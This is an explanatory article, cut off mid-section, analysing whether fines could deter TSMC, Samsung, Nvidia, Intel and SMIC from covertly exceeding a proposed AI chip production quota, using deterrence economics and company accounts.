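# Can fines deter large chipmakers from breaking a production quota?

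## Chip quotas, covert production and the three ceilings on a fine

A production quota on AI chips would be a legal limit on how many of these processors, or how many of the silicon wafers used for them, a manufacturer may produce in a given period. Some researchers who want governments to be able to slow AI development have proposed limiting supply at the factory, because developers need very large numbers of AI chips to train and run their models. A manufacturer under such a quota would have a strong reason to break it, since limiting supply raises the price of every chip. The usual legal penalty for companies that break rules for profit is a fine. Whether a fine can be large enough to deter some of the richest companies in the world depends on both economics and law. No chip quota is in force as of December 2026, so the evidence has to come from theory, company accounts and comparisons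 with other industries.

### The firms that make an AI chip

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A factory, or fab, prints the circuits of many chips onto each wafer, then cuts it into pieces called dies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

Chip designers such as Nvidia design and sell chips but don't own the factories that make them. They hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The dominant foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has the vast majority of world capacity at the 3- and 5-nanometre process generations, according to the research group Epoch AI. Samsung also runs leading-edge production lines, and Intel is trying to expand its foundry business, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*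 (2026).

The processor die is useless for AI work without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory chips that sit right beside the die and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and memory stacks on a shared base so that they work as one chip. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

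Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated this supply chain is using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. HBM scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000.

The stages of chip production differ in how much of their output goes into AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment use much of the remaining logic die output. Extra AI dies are therefore probably easiest to hide from an inspector at the wafer stage, among other products, and hardest at packaging,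 where nearly everything is for AI.

### What researchers have proposed

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest proposal for a quota. Governments would agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, and each country or bloc would divide its share of permitted output among its manufacturers. Models for the quota include the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use, and OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states that coordinates its members' output. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds and would log each batch of wafers on a tamper-proof ledger. Inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data.

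For firms that exceed the quota or falsify their data, Al Ramiah and colleagues list several penalties:

- suspension or revocation of the production licence
- fines or civil penalties
- a blacklist that cuts the firm off from inputs such as lithography tools and design software
- exclusion from public contracts or from regulated markets

The paper gives no amount for the fines and no method for setting one. In a separate passage, on identity checks for cloud customers, it cites the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 as a sign of how seriously regulators can pursue enforcement. That fine was for failures in a bank's customer checks, so it is little guide to what a chipmaker could earn by cheating.

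*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. The treaty would let chip production continue under monitoring that follows each chip from fabrication to a declared data centre. Production would stop where such monitoring is not feasible. The treaty's governing council, at first the United States and China, could also limit total yearly output, so that no country builds up enough spare capacity to race ahead after withdrawing. If monitoring and anti-smuggling measures proved infeasible, the alternative named in the paper is a ban on all new AI chips.

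The penalties in the MIRI draft fall on states. The council could demand extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend tougher measures. Punishing a company would be up to its own government. The draft requires governments to penalise people and organisations heavily enough to deter banned AI research, but its article on chip production has no matching clause for manufacturers.

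Some also advocate a complete halt. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a moratorium on new AI chips and argue that rival states could check it easily, since they would only have to confirm that nobody is making any. They grade the technology for verifiably shutting down a fab as highly ready, but give only a medium grade to inspections that check a running fab, for instance against a maximum number of chips. This is a drawback of quotas compared with bans, because a quota leaves the fab running and inspectors have to count the chips it makes.

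Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by the MIRI team. They cover technical measures such as chip tracking and inspections, but leave out the institutions that would settle disputes and penalise violations, along with legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. The literature therefore contains a good deal about detecting violations but very little about the size of fines, and none of these texts, in its provisions on chip production, works out how large a fine would have to be.

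Governments are not close to adopting a quota. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) placed international proposals of this kind at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. In September, President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of frontier models, and the executive behind it conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The US chip rule that *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) described in November concerns which buyers need extra safeguards and does not limit how many chips anyone makes.

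### Why a cap makes each extra chip valuable

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip costs $10,000 to make and competition keeps its price close to that. A quota then holds output far below what buyers want, and they bid the price up to $40,000. The chip still costs $10,000 to make, so the extra $30,000 is scarcity rent, the part of a price above production cost that exists because supply is restricted.

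A manufacturer earns that rent on every chip from a covert run, meaning production beyond the quota that it hides from inspectors. With these numbers, the gain (G) from 100,000 hidden chips is $3 billion after production costs. If a chip would sell above cost even without a quota, G includes that ordinary margin as well as the rent.

All three HBM suppliers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the lithography machines to go in them. This shortage comes from limited capacity, and high prices help to relieve it by funding more capacity. Under a quota, the extra production would be illegal, so the rent would last as long as demand did.

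Several things would limit G. A buyer who knows that the chips are illicit may insist on a discount. A very large covert run would also lower the market price, including the price of the violator's own legal chips. The violator may also have to share the rent, because a finished AI chip needs a designer, a foundry, a memory maker and a packager. A foundry that secretly made extra dies would still need HBM and a customer. Each firm that knowingly took part would want a portion of the rent and would weigh it against its own risk of punishment. Each additional firm would also add employees who could reveal the scheme.

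### When a fine deters

In the simplest economic model of fines, where punishment is certain, an offender breaks the rule if and only if the gain exceeds the fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this comparison to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century and to Gary Becker, who formalized it in economic terms in 1968.

Punishment for a covert run would not be certain. Let p be the detection probability, here the chance that inspectors find the run, that the authorities prove it and that punishment follows. Each step lowers p. A 70 percent chance of discovery followed by a 70 percent chance of proof already brings it down to about one half. Let F be the total the firm must pay if that happens, including any profits it has to hand back. A risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about the average outcome, expects to pay p times F, and the fine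 deters it when

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G / p.

The needed fine is G / p. In the example G is $3 billion, so if p is one half, the needed fine is $6 billion. A $5 billion fine would be too small, even though it exceeds the whole gain, because the firm would expect to pay only $2.5 billion, leaving an expected profit of $500 million. If p drops to one in ten, the needed fine is $30 billion.

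Much therefore depends on inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. If so, a covert run would have to happen in a fab that inspectors already know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits as tools for catching unauthorised production there. A manufacturer might try to write off working chips as defective. The MIRI draft guards against this for chips already in declared data centres by counting a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. A quota would need a similar rule at the factory. Nobody has used such inspections to enforce a chip quota, so any value of p is a guess.

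The fine needed to deter a violation depends on the violator's gain, although economists often start from the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the best fine equals the harm, so anyone who gains more than the harm they cause goes ahead and pays. This suits many kinds of pollution but not an absolute quota, where the aim is that no firm finds covert production worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell note in a footnote that if society gives no weight to the offender's gain, it will want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

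### The three ceilings

A legislature can set a fine of any size, but three limits determine how much of it a violator will pay.

The ability-to-pay ceiling is the most a firm can raise from its assets, its future profits and new capital. A firm that cannot pay the full penalty a court or regulator orders is judgment-proof, and the part beyond its means has no effect on its choices. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 model includes this limit by assuming that no fine can exceed the offender's wealth. When wealth is smaller than the harm, the best available fine takes everything the offender has and still deters too little, a point developed in Shavell's earlier work on judgment-proof firms. For simplicity, the model also assumes that the offender cannot use the gain itself to pay the fine, which Polinsky and Shavell admit is often unrealistic. It would be unrealistic for a covert production run,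 which earns cash. Any of that cash the firm still holds when the judgment arrives raises its ceiling, though money already paid out to shareholders may be beyond reach.

The legal ceiling is the largest fine that statute or constitutional law allows. It can limit a fine even when the firm could pay more. EU competition law, for example, caps a fine at 10 percent of the company's yearly worldwide turnover.

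The political ceiling is the largest fine that courts and governments are willing to impose and collect, given the harm to others. The industry's concentration helps inspectors, who have only a few plants to watch, but it also leaves customers without another supplier if a penalty cripples the violator. A fine that forced TSMC to cut production would hurt makers of phones and computers that had no part in the violation. Jurisdiction is another obstacle, because most AI chips come from Taiwan, whose diplomatic status is contested. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by their treaty without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Collecting a ruinous fine from Taiwan's most important company would require the Taiwanese government's cooperation or pressure from abroad.

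The lowest of the three ceilings determines the largest possible fine. Suppose that the firm in the example could pay $50 billion but the law caps the fine at $4 billion. With p at one half, the firm expects to pay $2 billion for a gain of $3 billion, so the fine does not deter it, however wealthy it is. Once a fine has reached a ceiling, it also stops rising with the size of the violation. A firm that has already hidden 100,000 chips can hide another 100,000 without increasing the fine, though the larger run may be easier to detect. Economists call the extra expected penalty for a larger violation marginal deterrence, and at a ceiling the fine itself no longer provides any.

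People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which ceiling a chipmaker would reach first, and whether that ceiling is lower than the fine needed to deter it. Four positions follow.

- Fines can be made large enough, because the leading chipmakers are very rich and good inspection keeps the needed fine within their means.
- The firm cannot pay the fine it would take, because scarcity rents are so large, and detection so uncertain, that the needed fine exceeds everything the company could raise.
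- The law caps the fine first, well before the company runs out of money.
- Fines need other penalties behind them, such as loss of the production licence, prison for executives or a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

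## The gain from a covert run compared with the largest possible fine

Suppose that a foundry of TSMC's size secretly makes 20,000 wafers beyond its quota. Each wafer yields 25 good accelerators, the processors that do most of the computing for AI, and each accelerator sells for $30,000 more than it costs to make. All of these numbers are assumptions. The run produces 500,000 accelerators, and the gain is

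G = 20,000 × 25 × $30,000 = $15 billion.

At a detection probability of 25 percent, the fine needed is $15 billion / 0.25 = $60 billion, and at 5 percent it is $300 billion.

### How realistic the example is

The figure of 25 accelerators per wafer starts from the sizes of the wafer and the die. A modern wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Lithography machines can print a rectangle of at most about 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, which limits a single die to about 858 square millimetres. Rectangles fit badly into a circle, so a wafer holds only about 60 dies of that size. Nvidia's recent accelerators join two very large dies, which gives about 30 accelerators per wafer before defects. The figure of 25 assumes that defects ruin one in six. Using a single large die per accelerator would roughly double the count, though each accelerator would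 be less powerful and would presumably earn a lower rent.

The $30,000 is harder to estimate, but it can be checked against Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so production costs were about 25 percent of its revenue. At that margin, an accelerator priced at $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make and leaves $30,000. Gross margin doesn't subtract research and design costs, but a firm doesn't pay those again when it makes extra copies of an existing chip. The example therefore assumes no more than Nvidia's present margin on a $40,000 product, and a tight quota could push the gain per accelerator well above that.

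The covert run would be tiny compared with TSMC's total output. TSMC shipped about 15 million wafers in 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), so 20,000 wafers would be 0.13 percent of a year's shipments. Most of the wafers shipped were made with older processes that are unsuitable for a leading accelerator. The operating income and margin in the same document imply revenue of about $122 billion for 2025, of which the 3- and 5-nanometre processes brought in roughly 60 percent. If wafers made with those two processes sell for $20,000 on average (another assumption), TSMC made about 3.7 million of them, and the covert run would be about half a percent of that total. A single fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month would need twelve days to complete the run, which would be 3.3 percent of its yearly output. Inspectors would have to distinguish a discrepancy of that size from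 normal variation in scrap and defect rates, perhaps long after the event, so p may be low.

Each wafer in the example yields $750,000 of rent. TSMC's average revenue per wafer in 2025, across all processes, was a little over $8,000. A foundry with no spare capacity would have to give up some legal sales to make room for the covert run, but these would be tiny compared with the rent.

### TSMC's accounts and a 10 percent cap

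TSMC had revenue of $46.72 billion and net profit of NT$763.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, 2026). The profit was about $23.9 billion in US dollars. Four such quarters would bring in about $187 billion of revenue and $95 billion of profit.

Under a turnover cap like the EU's 10 percent rule, TSMC's maximum fine would be about $18.7 billion, more than the $15 billion gain. But at p = 0.25 the firm expects to pay only $4.7 billion, so its expected profit from the run is $10.3 billion. The capped fine would deter the firm only if p exceeded 15 / 18.7, or about 0.80.

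TSMC could pay far more than $18.7 billion. TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026) lists $98.2 billion in cash and $12.0 billion in marketable securities at the end of June. These would cover a $60 billion fine, but the remaining $50 billion would be less than the $58 billion of liabilities due within a year. Paying in instalments would be easier. In the first half of 2026, TSMC generated $46.9 billion in cash from operations and spent $26.8 billion on plant and equipment. That left $20 billion before dividends, which suggests that the company could pay $60 billion in about a year and a half without drawing on its reserves or cutting investment.

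If a court could take all of TSMC's cash and securities, the $15 billion run would be unprofitable whenever inspectors' chance of detecting it, p, was above 14 percent. With the 10 percent cap, p would have to be above 80 percent.

If deterrence required a fine of $300 billion, the fine would exceed TSMC's total assets ($293.7 billion in June) and equal more than three years of its profit at the current rate. Whether TSMC could ever pay it would depend on what lenders and investors think its future profits are worth.

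The $18.7 billion figure also overstates the cap, because EU-style caps normally use revenue from the last completed business year and TSMC is growing fast. For a decision in 2026, the cap would be ten percent of 2025 revenue, or about $12.2 billion. That is less than the gain, so the firm would come out ahead even if it were certain to be fined. For a decision in 2027, the cap would be about $17.6 billion, based on 2026 revenue of about $176 billion projected from sales in the first three quarters and TSMC's forecast for the fourth.

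All of this treats the cap as a limit on the total payment. Suppose instead that the authorities first take back the $15 billion and then add a capped fine on top. A detected violator now loses G + C, where C is the cap, and the run is unprofitable when

p × (G + C) > G, or equivalently p > G / (G + C).

With these numbers, the threshold falls from 80 percent to about 45 percent, but inspectors would still have to catch and prove nearly half of all covert runs.

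### The break-even run and what happens beyond it

A capped fine does deter small runs. Let N be the number of wafers, k the number of accelerators per wafer and r the rent on each. The gain is N × k × r, and the firm breaks even when this equals p × C. The break-even run is therefore

N = (p × C) / (k × r) = (0.25 × $18.7 billion) / (25 × $30,000), or about 6,200 wafers.

A covert run breaks even at 6,200 wafers, where the gain is $4.7 billion. Any larger run is profitable if p stays the same, and 6,200 wafers is only about 0.04 percent of what TSMC shipped in 2025.

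The cap starts to weaken deterrence a little before the break-even point. Suppose the law sets the fine at five times the gain, which is more than enough to deter a run at p = 0.25, but caps it at $18.7 billion. The table shows the outcome for runs of different sizes, in billions of dollars.

| Wafers in the run | Gain | Fine | Expected fine | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
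| 5,000 | 3.75 | 18.7 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
| 6,200 | 4.7 | 18.7 | 4.7 | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 18.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 20,000 | 15.0 | 18.7 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| 40,000 | 30.0 | 18.7 | 4.7 | 25.3 |

Up to about 5,000 wafers, each extra wafer adds $750,000 to the gain and about $940,000 to the expected fine, so the firm does worse the more it makes. At 5,000 wafers the fine reaches the cap, and each further wafer still adds $750,000 to the gain but nothing to the expected fine. A firm that would expect to lose money on a small covert run can therefore expect to profit from a large enough one.

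This could be fixed if the probability of detection rose fast enough with the size of the run. With fines capped at $18.7 billion, the probability must reach 40 percent for a run of 10,000 wafers and 80 percent for 20,000. Beyond about 24,900 wafers, the gain exceeds the cap, so the fine would not deter the run even if detection were certain.

*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) argues that the traditional rule, which sets the penalty at the harm, rather than the gain, divided by the chance of punishment, is almost never necessary. Worse offenders usually face a higher chance of punishment, so a firm that behaves better lowers its risk as well as its penalty. The traditional rule leaves out this added incentive, which can make smaller penalties sufficient.

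That argument is only partly reassuring for a chip quota. It supports the idea that p rises with the run, but Craswell was considering penalties for things like toxic leaks, where a firm can never be sure of avoiding liability and too large a penalty leads to excessive caution. Craswell set aside cases where firms can be certain of meeting a clear legal standard. In those cases the penalty has to reach some minimum, but in theory it could rise without limit and do no harm, because firms can avoid it by complying. A production quota is close to this second kind of case. A government can safely threaten far more than G / p if inspectors count accurately, but if they sometimes miscount, an honest manufacturer could be fined too, which is some reason to limit the penalty.

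### The ceilings for five companies

The same calculation gives quite different results for other chip companies. To make the companies comparable, each figure below is the company's latest quarter multiplied by four. These figures describe present scale and are not forecasts.

Samsung made a net profit of 75.14 trillion won on revenue of 195.3 trillion won, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). The article's dollar conversion implies a rate of about 1,336 won to the dollar. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. Intel earned $3.32 billion on revenue of $16.51 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). The fifth company, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), is China's largest contract chipmaker. It made a profit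 of $428 million on revenue of $3.19 billion, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly net profit | Cash, equity or other sign of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 187 | 95 | 110 in cash and securities, 203 in equity |
| Samsung | 585 | 225 | 22 in cash dividends announced for one quarter |
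| Nvidia | 463 | 261 | 28 paid out to shareholders in one quarter |
| Intel | 66 | 13 | net loss of 11.4 over the first nine months of 2026 |
| SMIC | 12.8 | 1.7 | 8.2 in cash, 35 in equity |

The Samsung dividend is from EconoTimes' *Samsung's Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (2026). SMIC's cash for June 2026 and its equity for the end of 2025 are from the Hong Kong data service ET Net.

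The next table shows the largest gain that a fine could deter, calculated from these accounts in billions of dollars. It compares a 10 percent cap with a fine of one year's profit. A year's profit is a cautious estimate of the ability-to-pay ceiling, since a company can also use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

| Company | 10 percent of turnover | Gain deterred by the cap, p = 0.25 | Gain deterred by the cap, p = 0.5 | Gain deterred by a year's profit, p = 0.25 | Gain deterred by a year's profit, p = 0.5 |
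|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 18.7 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 24 | 48 |
| Samsung | 58.5 | 14.6 | 29.2 | 56 | 113 |
| Nvidia | 46.3 | 11.6 | 23.2 | 65 | 131 |
| Intel | 6.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 | unclear | unclear |
| SMIC | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The largest fine the law allows is far below the most that TSMC, Samsung and Nvidia could pay, because their profit margins are high. Ten percent of turnover is about ten weeks of profit for TSMC and nine weeks for Nvidia, but about nine months for SMIC, which has a much lower margin. A turnover cap is therefore most lenient towards the companies that earn the most from scarcity. A quota would probably make this worse, because it would raise margins while limiting sales volume.

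At p = 0.25, no company's cap deters the $15 billion run, though Samsung's comes close. Samsung's cap is raised by its sales of phones, televisions and other products, which account for about a quarter of it. The chip division brought in 147.1 trillion of the 195.3 trillion won. The cap also depends heavily on the current boom. Samsung's *Facts & Figures* puts 2025 sales at 333.6 trillion won, and a cap based on that year would be only $25 billion at the same exchange rate.

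Intel's row needs more caution than the others. The third-quarter profit followed heavy losses, which left the company with a net loss of $11.4 billion over the first nine months, as Europa Press reported in *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). Multiplying that quarter's profit by four is therefore no guide to what Intel could pay. Its shares also fell by as much as 30 percent the day after the results, which would have made it much more expensive to raise money for a fine by selling new shares.

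SMIC is the only company in the table that would clearly reach the ability-to-pay ceiling. The $60 billion fine needed to deter it exceeds its total assets, which were $52.3 billion at the end of 2025 according to ET Net. Some of its $35 billion of equity belongs to outside investors in its subsidiaries, who received about a third of its third-quarter profit. Even if a court could take all $35 billion, at p = 0.25 that fine would deter a covert run only if the gain were below about $8.8 billion.

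The 10 percent cap would be even weaker against SMIC, which would break even on a run of about 425 wafers if its accelerators earned the same rent as those in the example. SMIC's total capacity, converted to modern wafer sizes, is about 500,000 wafers a month, so 425 wafers is less than an hour of output at full capacity. Most of that capacity makes older kinds of chips, and a Chinese accelerator might earn a smaller rent. But the rent would have to be many times smaller for the cap to deter SMIC from a run of 20,000 wafers at these odds.

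### Who collects the rent

The calculation so far assumes that the manufacturer keeps the whole $15 billion. In practice, several companies would compete for it, and how they divide it determines whose balance sheet matters for deterrence.

Suppose first that TSMC sells the extra wafers at an ordinary price. At an assumed $20,000 per wafer and TSMC's latest gross margin of 66.4 percent, it would earn about $13,000 on each, or $270 million on the whole run. At p = 0.25, the fine needed to deter it would be about $1.1 billion, far below any of TSMC's ceilings. Nearly all of the $15 billion would go to the designer that sells the finished accelerators. A foundry would be foolish to take the risk on those terms, so the designer would have to pay it more than the ordinary price to cheat.

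Under a 10 percent cap, TSMC's expected fine is $4.7 billion, so that is the least it would accept from the designer for a covert run. The designer could pay that amount, which is 31 percent of the rent, and still keep $10.3 billion. The deal therefore goes ahead if the law punishes only the manufacturer.

Suppose the law also punishes a designer that knowingly takes part. For Nvidia, a fine of 10 percent of turnover would be about $46.3 billion, which is an expected fine of $11.6 billion at a detection probability of p = 0.25. TSMC and Nvidia would together expect to pay $16.2 billion for a gain of $15 billion, so no way of splitting the gain would make the deal worthwhile for both. Adding a memory maker of Samsung's size raises the total expected fine to $30.9 billion. The detection probability at which fines start to deter falls from 80 percent with TSMC alone to about 23 percent with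 TSMC and Nvidia, and to 12 percent with all three.

Fining the designer as well as the foundry may be the easiest way to make a turnover cap work, since it multiplies the total available fine without changing the percentage. The weakness is that the calculation assumes the authorities can prove the designer's involvement as often as the foundry's. A designer could say it believed its wafers were within the quota, and conspirators would try to keep the number of knowing participants small.

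A company that makes several parts of the accelerator needs fewer partners. Samsung makes both processors and high-bandwidth memory, so it could keep more of the rent and tell fewer outsiders about the run. Only Samsung's own cap would limit the total fine. At p = 0.25, the expected fine would be $14.6 billion and the gain $15 billion, so the run would be barely profitable.

Memory makers may be able to capture a large share of the gain from a covert run even when they have no part in it. *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026) reports that, in the present shortage, Samsung's average selling price for memory in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270 percent above its 2025 average. *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) puts its chip division's operating margin at about 72 percent in the third quarter. An accelerator maker that needs scarce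 memory has to pay those prices whether or not its processors are legal. Every dollar of rent that goes to an innocent memory supplier reduces the violator's gain, and therefore the fine needed to deter it.

A reseller has the opposite effect. A trading company could buy the extra accelerators near their ordinary price, sell them at the scarcity price and pass the profits to its owners. It could not pay a fine larger than its remaining assets, so a penalty of ten percent of turnover would hardly deter it. If it had $100 million left when the authorities caught it, its expected loss at p = 0.25 would be $25 million. The authorities would have to trace the profits to whoever controlled the reseller, or show that the manufacturer took payment for supplying it. Otherwise most of the gain would go to a company with almost nothing to lose, and TSMC's $110 billion would not add to the deterrent.

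### How the answer changes with the rent and the odds

The next table keeps the run at 500,000 accelerators and varies the rent and p. It gives the needed fine in billions of dollars.

| Rent per accelerator | Gain | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5 | 5.6 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| $30,000 | 15 | 16.7 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| $60,000 | 30 | 33.3 | 60 | 120 | 600 |

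The $18.7 billion cap on TSMC's fine is high enough to deter it in only three of these twelve cases, and two of those need near-certain detection. A fine equal to its cash and securities would be enough in nine. It would fall short if the chance of punishment were 5 percent and the rent $30,000 or more, or if the chance were 25 percent and the rent $60,000. For a company as rich as TSMC, the cap is therefore the main obstacle to deterrence across most of the table.

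The probability of detection, p, can vary much more than the rent. A sixfold rise in the rent multiplies the needed fine by six, whereas a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.05 multiplies it by 18. As Craswell pointed out, deterrence depends on the probability that the firm believes in. If executives think the chance of being caught is one in twenty, inspectors who would catch half of all covert runs deter them no better than poor inspectors would.

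The table also assumes that selling 500,000 extra accelerators doesn't lower the price. At $40,000 each they would sell for $20 billion, less than 5 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue at its current yearly rate, so in today's market they would probably have little effect on the price. A market under a strict quota would be smaller. Suppose legal output is five million accelerators a year and the extra half million push the price down from $40,000 to $38,000. The covert run would then earn $14 billion. But a company that collects the rent on all the legal accelerators would lose $2,000 on each of them, or $10 billion, so its net gain would be only $4 billion. The fine needed to deter the run at p = 0.25 would drop to $16 billion, which is within TSMC's cap.

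A rival with a tenth of the legal market would lose only $1 billion on its legal sales, so its net gain would be $13 billion and the fine needed to deter it would be $52 billion. A small producer would therefore gain more from the same covert run than a dominant one, and its maximum fine under a turnover cap would be smaller.

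## The case that fines can be made large enough

In most of the cases calculated above, TSMC could have paid the fine needed to deter it, but the legal cap on fines was too low. Supporters of fines would lift the cap, tie the fine to the violator's gain and pay for good inspection. They can cite a well-known argument in the economics of law that a government should raise fines as far as it can before spending more on catching offenders.

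### Becker's argument for high fines

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, looked for the combination of policing and punishment that costs society least. In slightly simplified notation, society's total loss from offences is

L = D + C + b × p × F × O.

Here D is the net damage from the offences, C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and O is the number of offences. The last term is the cost of punishment. Courts punish p × O offences, each punishment costs the offender F, and b is society's loss for every dollar the offender loses. For a fine, b is about zero because somebody else receives the money. For imprisonment, b is more than one because the prisoner loses freedom and earnings while taxpayers pay for guards and buildings.

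Suppose a government halves the chance that an offender is caught and fined, and doubles the fine. The expected fine stays the same, so risk-neutral offenders commit as many offenses as before and do as much harm. Enforcement costs fall because the government needs fewer inspectors and trials. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) compares a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of detection to a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance. Both have an expected value of $1,000, but the larger fine is cheaper to enforce. Becker concluded that, if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy combines a very large fine with a chance of punishment close to zero.

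Nobody can pay an unlimited fine, so Polinsky and Shavell's model caps the fine at the offender's wealth. By the same argument, the best fine in the model equals that cap, because at any lower fine the government could save money by raising the fine and reducing p, the probability of detection. Similar reasoning favors using fines before prison, because while the offender still has money, a government can raise the fine and shorten the sentence without weakening deterrence.

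The best policy in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model still tolerates some violations, because deterring people whose gain is almost as large as the harm they cause does little good and costs money. In Becker's special case, where the harm always exceeds the gain and enforcement costs nothing, the best policy is to make penalties high enough to eliminate the offence. Supporters of an absolute quota have to argue that covert chip production is close to this case.

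### Reasons to stop below the maximum

Later economists found several reasons to set fines below an offender's whole wealth. One is that people who dislike risk suffer more from a small chance of a ruinous fine than from a larger chance of a smaller fine with the same average cost. An extreme fine therefore causes extra suffering if some of these people will offend anyway.

Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, studied this problem for acts that society never wants, which is how supporters of a quota see covert production. In Kaplow's examples, each act does harm worth 1 and each person has wealth of 12. Ninety percent of people would gain 0.1 from the act, and the rest would gain 1. When detection is expensive, the best policy deters only the people with little to gain, and the fine is 9.84 even though offenders could pay about 11.9. When detection is cheap,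 the best policy deters everyone, and the fine is set at the maximum because nobody pays it. A quota that covers a few known fabs looks more like the case of cheap detection. Shareholders of a large company can also spread their money over many investments, which weakens the case for lowering fines to protect them from risk.

Mistakes by the authorities are a more serious worry. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, because they reduce the advantage of obeying the law. Let q be the chance that the authorities investigate a manufacturer, a the chance that they then clear a guilty one, and c the chance that they convict an innocent one. A covert run is unprofitable when

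q × (1 − a − c) × F > G.

If the gain is $15 billion, as in the earlier example, and q is 0.5, a is 0.4 and c is 0.1, the needed fine is $60 billion. An honest manufacturer then faces an expected fine of 0.5 × 0.1 × $60 billion, or $3 billion. If the authorities can cut wrongful convictions to one in a hundred without clearing more guilty firms, the needed fine falls to about $51 billion and the honest firm's expected fine to about $250 million. To reduce wrongful convictions, the law could, for instance, require inspectors to confirm any excess from two independent sets of records.

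Offenders also differ in wealth, whereas Polinsky and Shavell's basic model gives everyone the same amount. A fine that took all of TSMC's cash and securities would deter the $15 billion run if the chance of being caught, p, was above 14 percent. For SMIC, even a fine that took all of its equity would require a p of 43 percent. A government that followed Becker and cut spending on inspection until p was just high enough to deter TSMC would therefore fail to deter SMIC.

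Some offenders may also hide their wealth. In a model by Polinsky, the best fine for lying about one's wealth is the original fine divided by the chance that an audit exposes the lie. Hidden wealth is a bigger problem with private trading companies than with listed chipmakers, which publish audited accounts.

Finally, if a law took everything a company owned for any breach, however small, a company that broke the quota would have no reason to limit how far it went over. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this problem disappears if the expected penalty rises in step with the harm. For a quota, the equivalent is a fine that rises with the company's gain from the breach.

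### Fines that grow with the gain

American criminal law already contains such a rule. The ordinary maximum fine for an organisation convicted of a felony is $500,000 (U.S. Code, 2011), less than the $750,000 of rent on a single wafer in the example. But under a provision in the same section, often called the Alternative Fines Act, a court may impose a fine of up to twice the offender's gross gain or twice the gross loss to other people, whichever is greater (Department of Justice, 2024), unless working out the amount would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

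Suppose that the fine is m times the gain. The firm expects to pay p × m × G, so the fine deters it when

p × m × G > G, or equivalently p > 1 / m.

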